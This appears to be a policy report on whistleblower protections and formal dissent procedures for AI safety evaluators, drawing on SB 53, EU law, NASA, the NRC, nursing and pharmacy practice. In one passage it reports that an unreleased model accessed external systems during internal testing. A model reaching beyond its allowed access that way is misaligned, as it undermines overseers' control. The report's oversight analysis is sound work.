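From January 2027, the Attorney General must publish anonymised information each year about the reports from covered employees that the office has reviewed. This will give outsiders some idea of how often staff report to the state, but not of how often they use their companies' internal channels.

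### An evaluator, an engineer and a contractor

Suppose a large developer releases a model without completing the biological-weapons tests in its SB 53 framework, and three people who work there find out.

The first is the evaluator responsible for the tests. She is a covered employee, so she can report the violation to her manager, to the Attorney General, or through the anonymous channel, and she has all the remedies above.

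The second is an engineer who works on the billing system. He has no responsibility for risk, so he is not a covered employee, but he can rely on an older law, section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code. *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) explains that this law protects employees generally when they report violations of law to a government agency or inside their company. SB 53 expressly leaves that protection in place. Since skipping the tests now violates state law, the engineer can report it too. He has no statutory right to the anonymous channel, and SB 53 does not protect him if he reports a catastrophic danger that breaks no law.

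The third is a contractor who tests models for the company. She may know more about the missing work than most of the staff, but SB 53 defines a covered employee as an employee and does not mention contractors. Bommasani and colleagues had described contractor coverage as a central question. They thought including contractors could improve accountability but would require companies to set up additional channels and legal arrangements. Some people whom companies call contractors are legally employees, so she may still be covered, depending on her actual working arrangements. If she is not, she depends mainly on company policy, which at OpenAI covers contractors.

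### Whether a broken policy should be enough

The gap remains for commitments outside the SB 53 framework, such as those in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy or a company's internal launch rules. An employee who reports a breach of one of these commitments may be reporting legal conduct.

Bullock and Arnold, commenting on a draft of the California report, warned against laws that protect whistleblowers only if they report a breach of their company's safety policy. A company with a strict policy would then face more protected complaints than one with hardly any rules, so firms would have a reason to write weak policies. Bullock and Arnold preferred to base protection on how serious and likely the reported danger is. American law already has versions of this test. One federal statute protects disclosures about a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", another protects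 reports of hazardous conditions on the railways, and Illinois protects employees who report employer activity they believe in good faith to be dangerous.

Their objection is convincing against a law that protects only reports of broken policies, but it is weaker if the law also protects reports of danger, because no whistleblower would lose protection. Companies might still respond by making their policies vaguer, but SB 53 already gives them a reason to do that by fining them for breaking their own frameworks, and many frameworks were vague before it took effect.

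A test based on danger also works badly when the problem is missing evidence. An evaluator who never ran the last 12 person-days of tests can easily show that the rules required them, but she cannot say what they would have shown. A pure danger test protects her most when she has alarming results and least when her team was too small to get any. It therefore makes sense to protect both reports of danger and reports of broken rules, perhaps limiting the second kind to written commitments about serious risks so that not every missed internal deadline becomes a whistleblowing case.

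Even that might not cover a request for more staff made before anyone has broken a rule. Texas protects such a request in some circumstances when a nurse objects to an unsafe assignment.

### The European Union

Article 87 of the EU's AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblowing law, the 2019 Whistleblower Directive, to people who report breaches of the act. Under the act's timetable, this extension has applied since 2 August 2026. Each member state implements the Directive through its own laws, so details differ between countries.

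The Directive suits cases of missed safety work better than SB 53 does in two respects. It covers contractors, trainees and job applicants as well as employees, so the contractor in the example could have protection in Europe that she lacks in California. It also covers reasonable suspicions about breaches that are "very likely to occur", so if the planned launch would break the AI Act, the evaluator could make a protected report before day nine.

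The Directive sets out three ways to report. Employees can use an internal channel, which must acknowledge the report within seven days and give feedback within three months. The Directive encourages them to start there if the employer can deal with the problem effectively and they do not fear retaliation. They may also go directly to a public authority. They can generally go to the press or the public only if an authority has failed to take appropriate action in time, if the danger to the public is imminent or obvious, or if there is good reason to think that reporting to the authority would be futile or lead to retaliation.

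For the most capable models, the relevant authority is the AI Office, part of the European Commission, which supervises their developers. In November 2025 it opened an online tool through which people can report suspected breaches anonymously and answer follow-up questions. Article 87's legal protection for people who report breaches began nine months later.

Missing an evaluation could well breach the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of models with "systemic risk", roughly those capable enough to cause large-scale harm, to evaluate the models and reduce the risks. Unlike SB 53, the safety and security chapter of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice also covers resources. Companies that sign it agree to give the people responsible for managing systemic risk appropriate staff, money, information and computing power.

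The same chapter calls for a healthy risk culture. Its examples include letting staff challenge decisions about risk, reminding them every year of the whistleblower policy, and not retaliating against any who give the authorities well-founded information about systemic risks. The evaluator could cite the passage on resources when she asks for two more colleagues, but that would not guarantee she gets them. The Code does not say how many people are enough, and a company may be able to show compliance without following it.

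An employee in San Francisco can also use the AI Office's tool. But if her employer finds out and dismisses her, she will probably have to rely on American law. SB 53's list of protected recipients does not include foreign authorities.

### Bills in Congress and the states

No federal statute yet gives AI workers the protections that SB 53 gives them in California. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, H.R. 3460, has been in a House committee since May 2025. By 26 November 2026 it had not reached a markup, the session at which a committee amends and votes on a bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). As introduced, the bill would protect contractors as well as employees, and would cover reports about a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger even if no other law had been broken. A larger package that includes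 support for AI whistleblowers, H.R. 8516, was also waiting for a markup. Both bills will lapse unless Congress passes them before the session ends on 3 January, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

At the state level, Utah's HB 286 would have given whistleblowers a right to sue. It passed a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

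Other federal proposals could weaken existing protection. A Senate draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but it would also override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. In the House, the FRONTIER Act as introduced in July would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The act would preserve generally applicable state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

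Whistleblowing is not one of those three areas, but the ban could still weaken SB 53's protections. If a court decided that the ban applied to existing laws and struck down the duty to comply with a published framework, an employee who reported that a developer had broken its framework would no longer be reporting a violation of state law. Section 1102.5 would remain in force, but it would not protect the billing engineer in his case.

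That outcome became less likely in November. On the 19th, Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two authors, released a summary of a new version that would let states keep laws that are more protective, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She had not released the full text, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes.

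On the same day, three other members of the House published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which would require safety frameworks and incident reports nationwide. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the Act as "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states, but does not mention whistleblowers. Democrats will control both chambers from January, which may help such bills. But President Trump has resisted anything that might hinder the industry, and *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026) predicts that the bills will be hard to pass.

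### Confidentiality agreements and documents

A confidentiality agreement can generally forbid an employee from publishing trade secrets or giving them to a competitor or journalist. It cannot lawfully prevent a covered employee from making a report that SB 53 protects. Section 1102.5 also prohibits California employers from using internal policies to stop staff from reporting violations of law.

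The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 also allows a person to disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if the sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This exception helps someone who reports a breach of an SB 53 framework more than someone who reports a breach of an unpublished launch rule, because breaking an unpublished rule may not violate any law.

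An unenforceable agreement can still silence people who do not know it is unenforceable. In 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that the company's agreements could have this effect.

Taking documents is riskier than describing what they contain. SB 53 protects an employee for "disclosing" information, but it does not expressly allow her to copy files. A large download may break the company's access rules and expose customer data or secrets unrelated to the problem. Some safety test results would be dangerous if they reached someone willing to misuse them. The download also gives the employer an independent reason to dismiss her, which is what it needs to prove in a retaliation case. American courts tend to look at how she obtained the documents, how many she took, whether she needed them and who received them, so the result is hard to predict.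 The EU Directive protects more, because it generally covers the way a reporter acquired the information unless acquiring it was itself a crime.

The evaluator can avoid most of this risk by reporting that two people completed 18 of 30 person-days, giving the name and date of the test log, and saying who keeps it. An investigator can then request the log from the company. If she emailed her manager about the gap on day two, that email is also evidence, and she does not have to take a copy home.

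### Independent legal help

A company's lawyers represent the company, even if they sympathize with the employee. Its compliance staff generally act for the company too. An employee's own lawyer owes duties to her and must keep what she says confidential. That lawyer can tell her which law applies, whether it protects disclosures to the person she wants to tell, and how long she has to file a claim.

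It is best to get this advice before sending a report outside the company or copying anything, and to arrange it using a personal phone and email account. Whistleblower Aid and the Government Accountability Project, both American nonprofits, provide legal help to whistleblowers. The Signals Network supports whistleblowers in the United States and Europe, and AIWI specialises in people who work at AI companies. Another option is an employment lawyer in private practice, preferably one who has also handled trade secret cases. It is worth asking about cost at the first meeting, because under SB 53 a court can award legal fees only to an employee who wins.

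## Waivers, risk acceptance and formal dissent in engineering

The email an evaluator sends her manager on day two may help her in court later, but nobody has to answer it. Several US government agencies handle similar problems with procedures that require a particular person to answer, usually in writing.

### Who may grant a NASA waiver

NASA's technical requirements cover safety, workmanship, engineering standards and the steps a project must follow. Many flight projects at the Armstrong Flight Research Center need exceptions to these requirements because they have unique objectives or systems (NASA, 2021). NASA calls an exception a deviation if the project gets it before formally setting the requirement, and a waiver if the project gets it afterwards. Both need approval from the proper authority, and much of the procedure is for identifying that authority.

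Permission to waive a requirement generally has to come from whoever is responsible for it. NASA's *Waiver Process*, training material from around 2008, uses the example of a pressure tank. The agency sets a minimum safety factor, the margin by which the tank must be stronger than its expected load, and the project adds some margin of its own. The project can later approve dropping its extra margin, but going below the agency's minimum requires approval from a *technical authority*, a specialist who oversees the project without running it. Similarly, an AI company could let a team leader drop tests that the team had added on its own initiative, but not tests that the company had promised in its safety framework.

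NASA has technical authorities for engineering, for safety and mission assurance, and for health and medicine. It adopted the system after the board investigating the loss of the space shuttle Columbia recommended an independent engineering authority, according to NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs*. The agency's safety chief can grant exceptions to mission assurance requirements and delegates most of that power to the technical authority on each project. Under NASA's general safety rules, the chief keeps the decision on some subjects, including orbital debris. Projects may not get to decide on debris because it endangers other operators' spacecraft.

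The project makes the request. Under NASA's procedure at Ames Research Center, the requester may need the centre's approval before going to headquarters, and must get direction from the headquarters owner of the requirement and the centre's safety director. Some requests need two technical authorities to agree, such as those for engineering and safety, according to NASA's software handbook. When a software project requests the change through its table of requirements, the authority signs the table. NASA also requires the project to archive its reasons where people can retrieve them.

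NASA's *Waiver FAQs*, also from around 2008, allowed a team to attach several requests to one form early in a project, but required it to submit each waiver separately after the review that ended the planning phase. A late request is more likely to come from schedule trouble than from an unusual design, so it makes sense to decide it by itself.

### Plans of action in federal information security

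A NASA waiver removes a requirement, at least for one project. In computer security, US federal agencies often keep the requirement and use a *plan of action and milestones* to record when they expect to meet it. These plans are part of the method in *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018), published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes security guidance for the government.

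Suppose an assessor finds that a benefits database lacks the two-step login that the agency's security rules require. The system's owner records the weakness and plans the repair. At CMS, the agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid, the plan lists the people, technology and funding the repair needs, its milestones and the scheduled completion dates. Staff track the plan in a central system.

An *authorising official*, a senior manager accountable for the system's risk, then decides whether it may run. In a draft of an earlier edition, NIST described the official's explicit acceptance of the risk as the last step before a system goes into operation. According to a NIST question-and-answer sheet, the 2018 edition moved the plan into the assessment step, so the plan should be ready before the official decides. The official can see what is missing, what the repair will require and when it should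 be finished, and formally accepts the risk in the meantime.

A plan that lists the people and time needed to finish the missing tests suits an understaffed evaluation better than a waiver does, because nobody on the team thinks the tests are unnecessary. But the plan's completion date is a forecast, often made by the same people who lacked the resources, and an official who has accepted the risk once may well accept it again if the tests aren't finished by that date.

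### Objecting before a decision

Waivers and plans of action do not settle technical disagreements, so some agencies also have procedures for formal dissent. NASA has used that term since 2020, when its offices responsible for engineering, safety and health proposed it to replace "dissenting opinion" (NASA, 2020). The agency can proceed despite dissent, as it did in 2006 when it launched a shuttle over the objections of its chief engineer and its head of safety.

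The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, has separate procedures for draft documents and for positions that it has already adopted.

Several NRC employees normally have to agree to an important document before a manager signs it. Someone who wrote, contributed to or reviewed the draft can refuse and file a *non-concurrence* to explain why. NRC (2020) normally requires her to discuss the problem informally first. If that fails, she tells her supervisor that she intends to object, and should submit a form within five business days. She uses the form to give her reasons, describe the possible effect on the agency's mission and propose alternatives. She can also ask for a written evaluation.

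The objector's supervisor must read and sign the form, and can join the objection. If the objector asked for an evaluation, a coordinator agrees a summary of the issues with her, then records what the agency did about them or why it did nothing, in enough detail for an independent reader to follow. A senior manager above the person who will sign the disputed document normally approves this explanation. Colleagues who had already agreed to the draft receive the completed form and may withdraw their agreement.

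The manager normally cannot sign the document until this process is finished, and the process has no fixed time limit. Managers are supposed to move the document's due date if necessary and should not hold the objector responsible for the delay. If the agency rejects her view, she still has to do the work that follows from its decision.

An employee who disagrees with a document can also ask her managers to remove her name from it. This request does not count as a non-concurrence and nobody has to answer it in writing, although her supervisor must tell the person signing the document about her disagreement. An AI company that only lets evaluators withhold their signatures would be giving them this weaker right.

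### Objecting after a decision

Once the NRC has adopted a position, an employee or contractor can challenge it by filing a *differing professional opinion*. Under NRC (2023), the submission describes the agency's position, the objection, the likely consequences if the agency does not change its position, and possible alternatives. The submitter also rates the issue's urgency, safety significance and complexity as high, medium or low. The agency does not accept anonymous submissions under this procedure, but a manager can file on behalf of an employee who wants her name kept confidential.

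The 2023 directive had a target for each stage:

| Stage | Target in business days |
|---|---|
| Screen the submission | 10 |
| Try to settle it informally | 10 |
| Appoint a panel | 10 |
| Panel investigates and reports | 75 |
| Senior manager decides | 30 |
| Total | 135 |

That is roughly six months. The panel normally has three members, one chosen from a list that the submitter may supply. Members should not have authority over the submitter and, as far as possible, should not have helped form the disputed position. They should also not consider the submitter's motives or qualifications.

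The panel only advises, however. The head of the office or region that produced the disputed document normally makes the decision, and may have approved the document in the first place. That official must explain the decision in a memorandum. Employees, but not contractors, then have 15 business days to appeal to the agency's executive director or, for some offices, to the commissioners. The directive's target for resolving an appeal was 77 business days.

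### How often staff dissent, and how long it takes

NRC employees use the two procedures about ten times a year or less, while the agency makes thousands of decisions, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). This may be because informal discussion settles most disputes, as the NRC intends, or because staff rarely think a formal argument with management is worth the trouble. Non-concurrences have historically taken 59 business days, and the agency has not always met its 135-day target for differing opinions.

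The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), a think tank that supports advanced nuclear power, recommended making the differing opinion process faster and matching the response to the safety significance of each issue. In March 2026, the NRC cut its target times to 11–15 business days for non-concurrences and 11–21 for differing opinions. Staff now rank each objection by safety significance, check whether the agency has already answered it, and assign people to work on it full-time until it is resolved. Two trial cases took an average of 7.5 business days.

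Two cases are too few to show that the reviews remain thorough. The agency was also under pressure from a law and an executive order to work more efficiently, so it had reason to want shorter disputes whether or not the objections were sound. Mike King, its executive director for operations, told Nuclear News that many of the issues were "not all that safety significant". He may be right, but under the new ranking someone has to judge an objection's importance before anyone has fully examined it.

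It is unclear how often objectors change a decision. The NRC has published a chart of non-concurrences filed each year from 2007 to 2019, but it does not show how many succeeded. One recent objection apparently failed. In a paper proposing changes to reactor inspections, NRC staff told the commissioners that they had considered a non-concurrence about the criteria for screening inspection findings. Knowing of the objection, the commissioners approved the proposal, including the criteria, on 25 March 2026.

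For the evaluator with nine working days, making the launch wait for the review matters more than finishing the review quickly. Even the NRC's new 11-day minimum would run past her launch date, and a procedure that starts after the decision would not help her much. If nobody could sign the launch approval until she had an answer, her managers would have a strong reason to give her one quickly.

### What a usable record contains

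A short record can borrow from all of these procedures. It should identify the exact requirement and its source, because at NASA the source determines who may waive it. It should also include the cause and the resources needed, as in the plan of action, and the proposed alternatives and a reasoned answer, as in the NRC's form. For a nine-day problem, the record should also set a deadline for the answer.

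Filled in for the invented evaluation team, the record might look like this. It is an illustration, not any company's form.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Requirement and source | Test whether the model helps users break into computer networks (company launch rules) |
| What is missing | 12 of 30 person-days, including every test of a complete break-in |
| Cause | Two evaluators for nine working days |
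| Resulting risk | The model may be able to guide an unskilled user through a complete break-in, and we would not know before release |
| Interim measures | If the launch goes ahead: vetted customers only, with the model's ability to run code switched off |
| Decision requested | Two more evaluators from the morning of day four, or a launch six working days later |
| Decider | The executive who approves the launch (by name) |
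| Answer needed by | End of day three |
| Answer | No more evaluators are available. Launch on day nine with the interim measures. The two evaluators finish the tests by day fifteen. I accept the risk until then. (Signed and dated) |
| Expiry | End of day fifteen. Customers lose access unless the tests are complete and the decider has approved the results |

On day two, the evaluator can write the first eight entries in perhaps 15 minutes. She does not get the people she asked for, but the executive now knows what is missing and the team has a date for finishing it.

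The evaluator might still think the answer is wrong. Switching off the model's ability to run code may achieve very little, because a vetted customer could copy code from the model and run it elsewhere. She then has a technical disagreement as well as a shortfall, and could reasonably attach a formal dissent and ask someone above the executive to answer it. The NRC tells objectors to avoid naming colleagues or writing anything derogatory. That is good advice for her too, except that she has to name the decision-maker.

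### Safety cases and missing evidence

A record like this depends on someone noticing the gap and being willing to write it down. A *safety case* could also expose the gap. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries used them first, and researchers are now debating how to apply them to the most capable AI systems.

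In the example, the developer's main claim might be that the model does not give users dangerous help with breaking into networks. The developer would support it with three narrower claims: the model cannot carry out the difficult individual steps, it cannot combine the steps into a complete break-in, and its safeguards block most requests for help. Each claim then needs evidence. The team has not tested a complete break-in, so it has no evidence for the claim about combining steps. A reader of the safety case would see this gap even if the evaluators had never complained about their workload.

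Developers could apply the same method to training. OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards, while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). An unreleased model had accessed external systems during internal testing. In a safety case for resuming such a run, the company would have to argue that its new barriers work, and any untested barrier would be easy to see.

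An author under pressure can get around this by rewriting the claim to fit the evidence. If the developer claims only that the model fails at individual steps, the safety case no longer shows the gap. A reviewer therefore has to check both that the claims cover the danger and that the evidence supports them. Writing the argument also takes skilled work, and the team in the example is already 12 person-days short. The evaluator would still need the one-page record to ask for help, because a safety case need not include a request or a deadline.

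### When waivers become routine

The main objection to these procedures is that companies can sign waivers instead of fixing problems. An executive can sign a waiver in a minute, whereas finding two evaluators may take weeks. If nothing goes wrong after the first waiver, the second feels safer, although the company may just have been lucky. NASA repeatedly waived a restriction concerning the shuttle's O-ring seals before the Challenger accident. Having a form to sign can even make an executive more comfortable about skipping a test, because she can point to a completed procedure if questioned later.

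An expiry date on an exception helps if reaching it has a consequence. In the invented record, customers lose access at the end of day fifteen unless an executive renews the exception. If she only got a reminder that day, she could keep renewing it, and the missing tests might never run. A company could make renewal harder by requiring a more senior signature each time.

Reporting the number of waivers to the board helps it spot patterns. Any single waiver may look reasonable, but a board that sees eleven waivers of the same test in a year can conclude that the team is too small or the test is not worth keeping. Managers may respond by combining several shortfalls in one form or by not recording them. NASA's old rule that late waivers must be submitted separately would stop them from combining shortfalls. Unrecorded shortfalls are harder to catch, though a board should be suspicious if a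 company releases many models in a hurry and reports no waivers.

Independent approval addresses the executive's conflict of interest. NASA's *Technical Authority Process* cites the principle that "an individual cannot grade his or her own work". Under the interim rules it describes, an engineering authority who also helped to manage a programme could waive a requirement in his or her own area only if another engineering authority without that dual role agreed. By this standard, the executive in the invented record should not be the only person to sign, since she is probably under pressure to launch. The head of security or a member of the board's safety committee could sign as well. They would not be fully independent, because colleagues at one company often answer to the same chief executive and may own its shares.

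When a waiver is needed because of a temporary staff shortage, giving it an automatic expiry date probably helps most, because the company can finish the tests if it has to. If every launch for a year needs the same waiver, the shortage is no longer temporary, and the board should either pay for the test or openly drop the requirement.

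## Staffing objections in medicine and pharmacy

Nurses, doctors and pharmacists often face the simplest form of the AI evaluator's problem, with too few people on duty to do the work safely. Several countries and US states have given them a way to report this in writing. The schemes differ most in timing. In some, staff object before the work begins, when a manager can still find more people. In others, they record what went wrong afterwards.

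### Objecting before the shift

Many unionised nurses in the United States use an *assignment-despite-objection form*. Suppose a nurse starting a night shift finds she has eight patients but thinks she can safely look after only five. She tells her supervisor and asks for help. If none comes, she records the staffing and her reasons for objecting on the form, gives copies to the supervisor and her union, and works the shift.

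The form shows that the nurse accepted the patients under protest, so the hospital can't later claim that nobody warned it. The union's contract with the hospital determines who has to respond and how fast. In some hospitals, a committee of nurses and managers discusses the forms. But a union and a hospital can't bind the state board that licenses nurses, so the form alone does not protect her licence.

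Nurses in Texas have a duty to keep patients safe and to accept only assignments that suit their abilities. A nurse given an unsafe assignment may therefore break her profession's rules by accepting it or lose her job by refusing. Texas law offers her *safe harbor*, which lets her accept the assignment and ask other nurses to judge it. The Texas Occupations Code's *Request for Peer Review Committee Determination* (2025) extends a nurse's duty to a patient to include administrative decisions that directly affect her ability to carry out that duty, so she can challenge staffing decisions as well as medical ones.

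A Texas nurse must invoke safe harbor before she begins the disputed work, according to the Texas Board of Nursing's *General Information About Safe Harbor* (2020). She can also invoke it mid-shift if the assignment changes enough that she expects harm to patients. Her initial request gives the date, time and place, the name of the person who made the assignment, and a brief reason. If patients need her immediately, she can object aloud, and her supervisor must write the request down for both of them to sign. She then has until the end of her shift to write a full account of the staffing, the circumstances and the duty she believes the assignment would violate.

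Employers with at least eight nurses generally need a committee to review such requests. The Texas Board of Nursing's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that nobody with authority over personnel decisions about the nurse may sit on the committee, and that the supervisor who made the assignment may appear only as a witness. These rules keep the person under pressure to fill the shift from judging the objection, though most committee members may still work for the same hospital.

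The committee has 14 calendar days from the nurse's request to reach a finding, so a supervisor who delays the paperwork leaves the committee less time. Under the Texas Board of Nursing's *BON Safe Harbor Resources for Facilities* (2020), the chief nurse then has 48 hours to tell the objector the finding and whether she agrees with it. She can reject the finding but must record her reasons.

In a staffing dispute, the shift is over long before the review ends. The nurse normally does the work while she waits, and can refuse only in narrower circumstances, for example if someone asks her to falsify a record or she lacks the basic skills for the task. Her employer may not punish her for requesting a review in good faith, and the nursing board may not discipline her for doing the disputed work while the review is pending. The protection from board discipline ends 48 hours after she learns the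 result, but the ban on employer retaliation does not expire.

If the supervisor finds more staff an hour later, the request remains valid and the nurse decides whether the review goes ahead. The rule is sensible because a hospital that has to find extra staff at the last minute every night still has too few nurses.

Safe harbor has no effect on a nurse's civil or criminal liability. The committee's proceedings are confidential, and lawyers generally cannot use them as evidence in a civil case, so a nurse sued by a patient may be unable to rely on a finding that the assignment was unsafe.

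### The German overload notice

Workers in any occupation in Germany can send their employer an *Überlastungsanzeige*, or overload notice. The notice is based on the Arbeitsschutzgesetz, the workplace safety law, which requires employees to look after their own safety and that of people affected by their work, and to report serious and immediate dangers at once. The law does not use the word "overload", so employers and staff councils have worked out the details themselves.

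*Merkblatt Überlastungsanzeige* (2022), from EKHN, a regional Protestant church and employer, explains that an overload notice prompts the employer to act and can help the worker defend against later claims for damages. The conditions it lists as worth reporting include too many tasks in too little time because of a lack of staff, which describes the understaffed evaluation well.

The Universität Gießen offers more practical guidance. It asks workers to describe the specific situation and its likely consequences, list the tasks that will not get done or will have to take priority, and mention any earlier warning that brought no result. Workers can sign as a group, which makes it harder to dismiss the notice as one person's inability to cope. The notice must also arrive early enough for the employer to react, so an AI evaluator could meet that condition by writing on day two but not on day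 nine.

A case from Lower Saxony tested whether an employer could punish an employee for filing a notice. In September 2016, a psychiatric hospital in Göttingen sent a nurse to cover a shift on another ward. She reported in writing that she considered the staffing too thin. The Arbeitsgericht Göttingen's *Abmahnung einer Pflegefachkraft* (2017), published before the hearing, mentions one trainee due to work with her, while *Achtung Risiko* (2019), from the German nurses' association DBfK, mentions two. The hospital gave her an *Abmahnung*, a formal warning that can be a step towards dismissal.

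The nurse sued and won. The hospital appealed to the state labour court, lost again and had to withdraw the warning. Both courts judged the notice by her own view of the danger, so she did not have to prove that patients had been at risk. This standard is useful for anyone reporting a shortfall early, because if employers could punish every mistaken notice, careful people would wait until they were certain, and by then it would often be too late to add staff. But she had to go through two rounds of litigation over a single shift, which most people would probably want to avoid.

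### Exception reports in England

Resident doctors in England, who are qualified but still in training, mostly record problems after they happen. Under a contract introduced in 2016, they file an *exception report* when their work differs from their agreed schedule. They might have stayed late, missed a break or missed teaching, according to *What the exception reporting reforms in England mean for GP registrars* (2026) by the British Medical Association (BMA), the doctors' union.

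Each employer has a *guardian of safe working hours*, a senior person who oversees the reports and can impose fines. For example, NHS Employers, which represents health service employers in negotiations, says a fine applies if a doctor has missed at least 25% of her contractual breaks and the employer has validated her report. The money goes into a local fund, which employers must spend on trainees' education, training and working environment (NHS England, 2026). A department that overworks its doctors therefore loses money, but the hospital keeps it, so the fine works better as a signal to managers than as a punishment for the whole organisation.

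The BMA found the exception reporting system slow and discouraging, and in March 2025 it entered a formal dispute with the government over delays in reforming it. The two sides reached a deal that September, and the new rules took effect on 4 February 2026. Among other changes, reports now go to the human resources department instead of the doctor's medical supervisor, according to *Resident doctors agree reforms to exception reporting system*. A trainee may well hesitate to send a complaint about her hours to the senior doctor who assesses her progress. An AI evaluator has the same difficulty if the manager who set the launch date also writes her performance review.

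When doctors start work or change employer, site or rota, employers must now give them access to the reporting system within seven calendar days. The BMA's *Exception reporting in England* (2026) describes rolling fines for employers who miss that deadline. Employers can also be fined for failing to protect a doctor's confidentiality. Each doctor submits a test report to check that the system works, and an AI company could easily do the same for its own hotline.

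The reforms also let doctors choose between pay and time off for all extra hours (Ireland, 2025, *Doctors leaders agree on exception reporting reforms*). This gives them a practical reason to file reports, but it also makes the totals harder to interpret, because a hospital with many reports may have dangerous rotas or just doctors who claim for every extra half hour.

Exception reports become useful as they accumulate, although a single report can't bring another doctor to the ward that night. If reports show that every doctor on one rota keeps leaving two hours late, the employer can hardly blame individuals and should review the work schedule. Evaluators could keep a similar log of tests they cut short.

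### Staffing forms in pharmacies

American pharmacy boards went further than most health regulators by making staffing complaints part of the rules for operating a pharmacy. A pharmacist in a chain store has a professional duty to dispense safely, but someone at headquarters decides how many technicians she gets. A review by the California State Board of Pharmacy (2022) describes an early example from Oklahoma, where a rule requires every pharmacy to have a staffing form on hand. One copy goes to the supervisor, and the store keeps another for inspectors.

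Ohio's rule followed years of complaints. In a survey by the state's pharmacy board, half of the 4,159 respondents said their workload and staffing did not allow them to care for patients safely, according to Becker's Hospital Review. In September 2021, board investigators visited a CVS store in Canton and found one pharmacist, one technician and one other worker, with ten cars waiting at the drive-through. A month later, the store was more than a month behind on prescriptions. Becker's Hospital Review's *Ohio fines 1 CVS store $250K for understaffing* reports that in February 2023 the board fined the store and put it on probation. The board also ordered CVS to staff the store sufficiently and create a way for employees to raise staffing concerns without retaliation.

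In May 2024, the board made such a process compulsory for all outpatient pharmacies. Virginia introduced its own version as an emergency rule in September 2023 and made it permanent in August 2025. The Virginia Administrative Code's *Pharmacy working conditions* and the Ohio Administrative Code's *Requests for additional staff and reports of staffing concerns* have the same basic design but require different things of the employer.

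| | Virginia | Ohio |
|---|---|---|
| Format | The board's form, or one with identical information | Any process that the pharmacy documents |
| First recipient | The pharmacist's immediate supervisor | The pharmacist's immediate supervisor |
| Employer's answer | Acknowledgement, then the corrective action or a justification for inaction | A written response |
| Deadline | None fixed; the employer must resolve issues "in a timely manner" | 14 business days for the response |
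| Records | The pharmacy keeps the form for three years and produces it within 48 hours if the board asks | The pharmacy keeps the request and response for three years, ready for immediate inspection |
| Protection | No workplace discipline for a good-faith report | No dismissal, suspension, transfer, or loss of pay, benefits or promotion for a good-faith report |

Virginia lets a manager decide against hiring anyone, but the manager has to write down why, and an inspector can read the explanation up to three years later. Ohio's fixed deadline is easier to enforce. It is also shorter than it looks, because the Ohio Board of Pharmacy's *Outpatient Pharmacy Minimum Standards* (2024) counts every day the pharmacy is open, except holidays, as a business day. A pharmacy that opens seven days a week has to answer in about two weeks.

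Two weeks is still too long for a pharmacist with ten cars waiting outside, so both states give her some control over the work. In Virginia, the owner may not overrule a pharmacist who is on duty alone and decides that she can't safely give vaccinations. An owner who does so may put the pharmacy's permit at risk, according to the Virginia Board of Pharmacy's *Regulations Governing the Practice of Pharmacy* (2025). Ohio lets pharmacies choose between a similar rule and a written policy with concrete steps for limiting services. The pharmacist can then reduce the workload to what the current staff can handle while she waits for more staff.

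A Virginia pharmacist may also bypass her employer and report a staffing problem directly to the board if she thinks it needs immediate review. Ohio accepts complaints about violations through an online form and keeps the complainant's identity confidential.

Ohio also has a safeguard that does not depend on anyone complaining. A pharmacy has three business days to fill a new prescription, with exceptions for problems such as drug shortages. If it falls behind, it must take remedial action, and each late prescription counts as a separate violation. When inspectors find the delay, the pharmacy must choose a remedy such as shorter opening hours, transferring prescriptions with the patient's consent, or more staff. An AI company could set a similar trigger, so that a launch review automatically stops if fewer than, say, 90% of the required tests are complete.

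### How often staff object, and what changes

Nobody knows how often these forms lead to more staff, largely because of where the forms go. The Texas board tells nurses not to send it their requests, since the employer's committee handles them. Pharmacies in Virginia and Ohio keep the forms in the store, where the board sees them if it inspects. German notices go to the employer. Unions collect and count the American objection forms. Their counts can be useful in a pay dispute but omit nurses who never filed and hospitals without a union.

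England has the most systematic records, but they are local. Guardians report on their own employers. Arthur's *GoSW Lead Employer Report*, for example, covers the last three months of 2025. Comparing two hospitals using these records would be risky even if the arithmetic were correct, because the hospital with more reports from doctors may have worse rotas, or it may have a guardian whom the doctors trust.

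Staff probably report too little. When the English deal was announced, the leaders of the BMA's resident doctors committee said that too many doctors were not reporting extra hours or missed training, according to Healthcare Management's *Deal ensures resident doctors will be paid fully for additional hours*. A union negotiating for paid overtime has an interest in saying so, but NHS Employers, which negotiated opposite the union, also told hospitals to expect more reports after the reform until they had fixed the underlying schedules. If making a form easier and more confidential increases its use, some problems were going unreported before. The new option of being paid for extra hours could also explain part of any increase.

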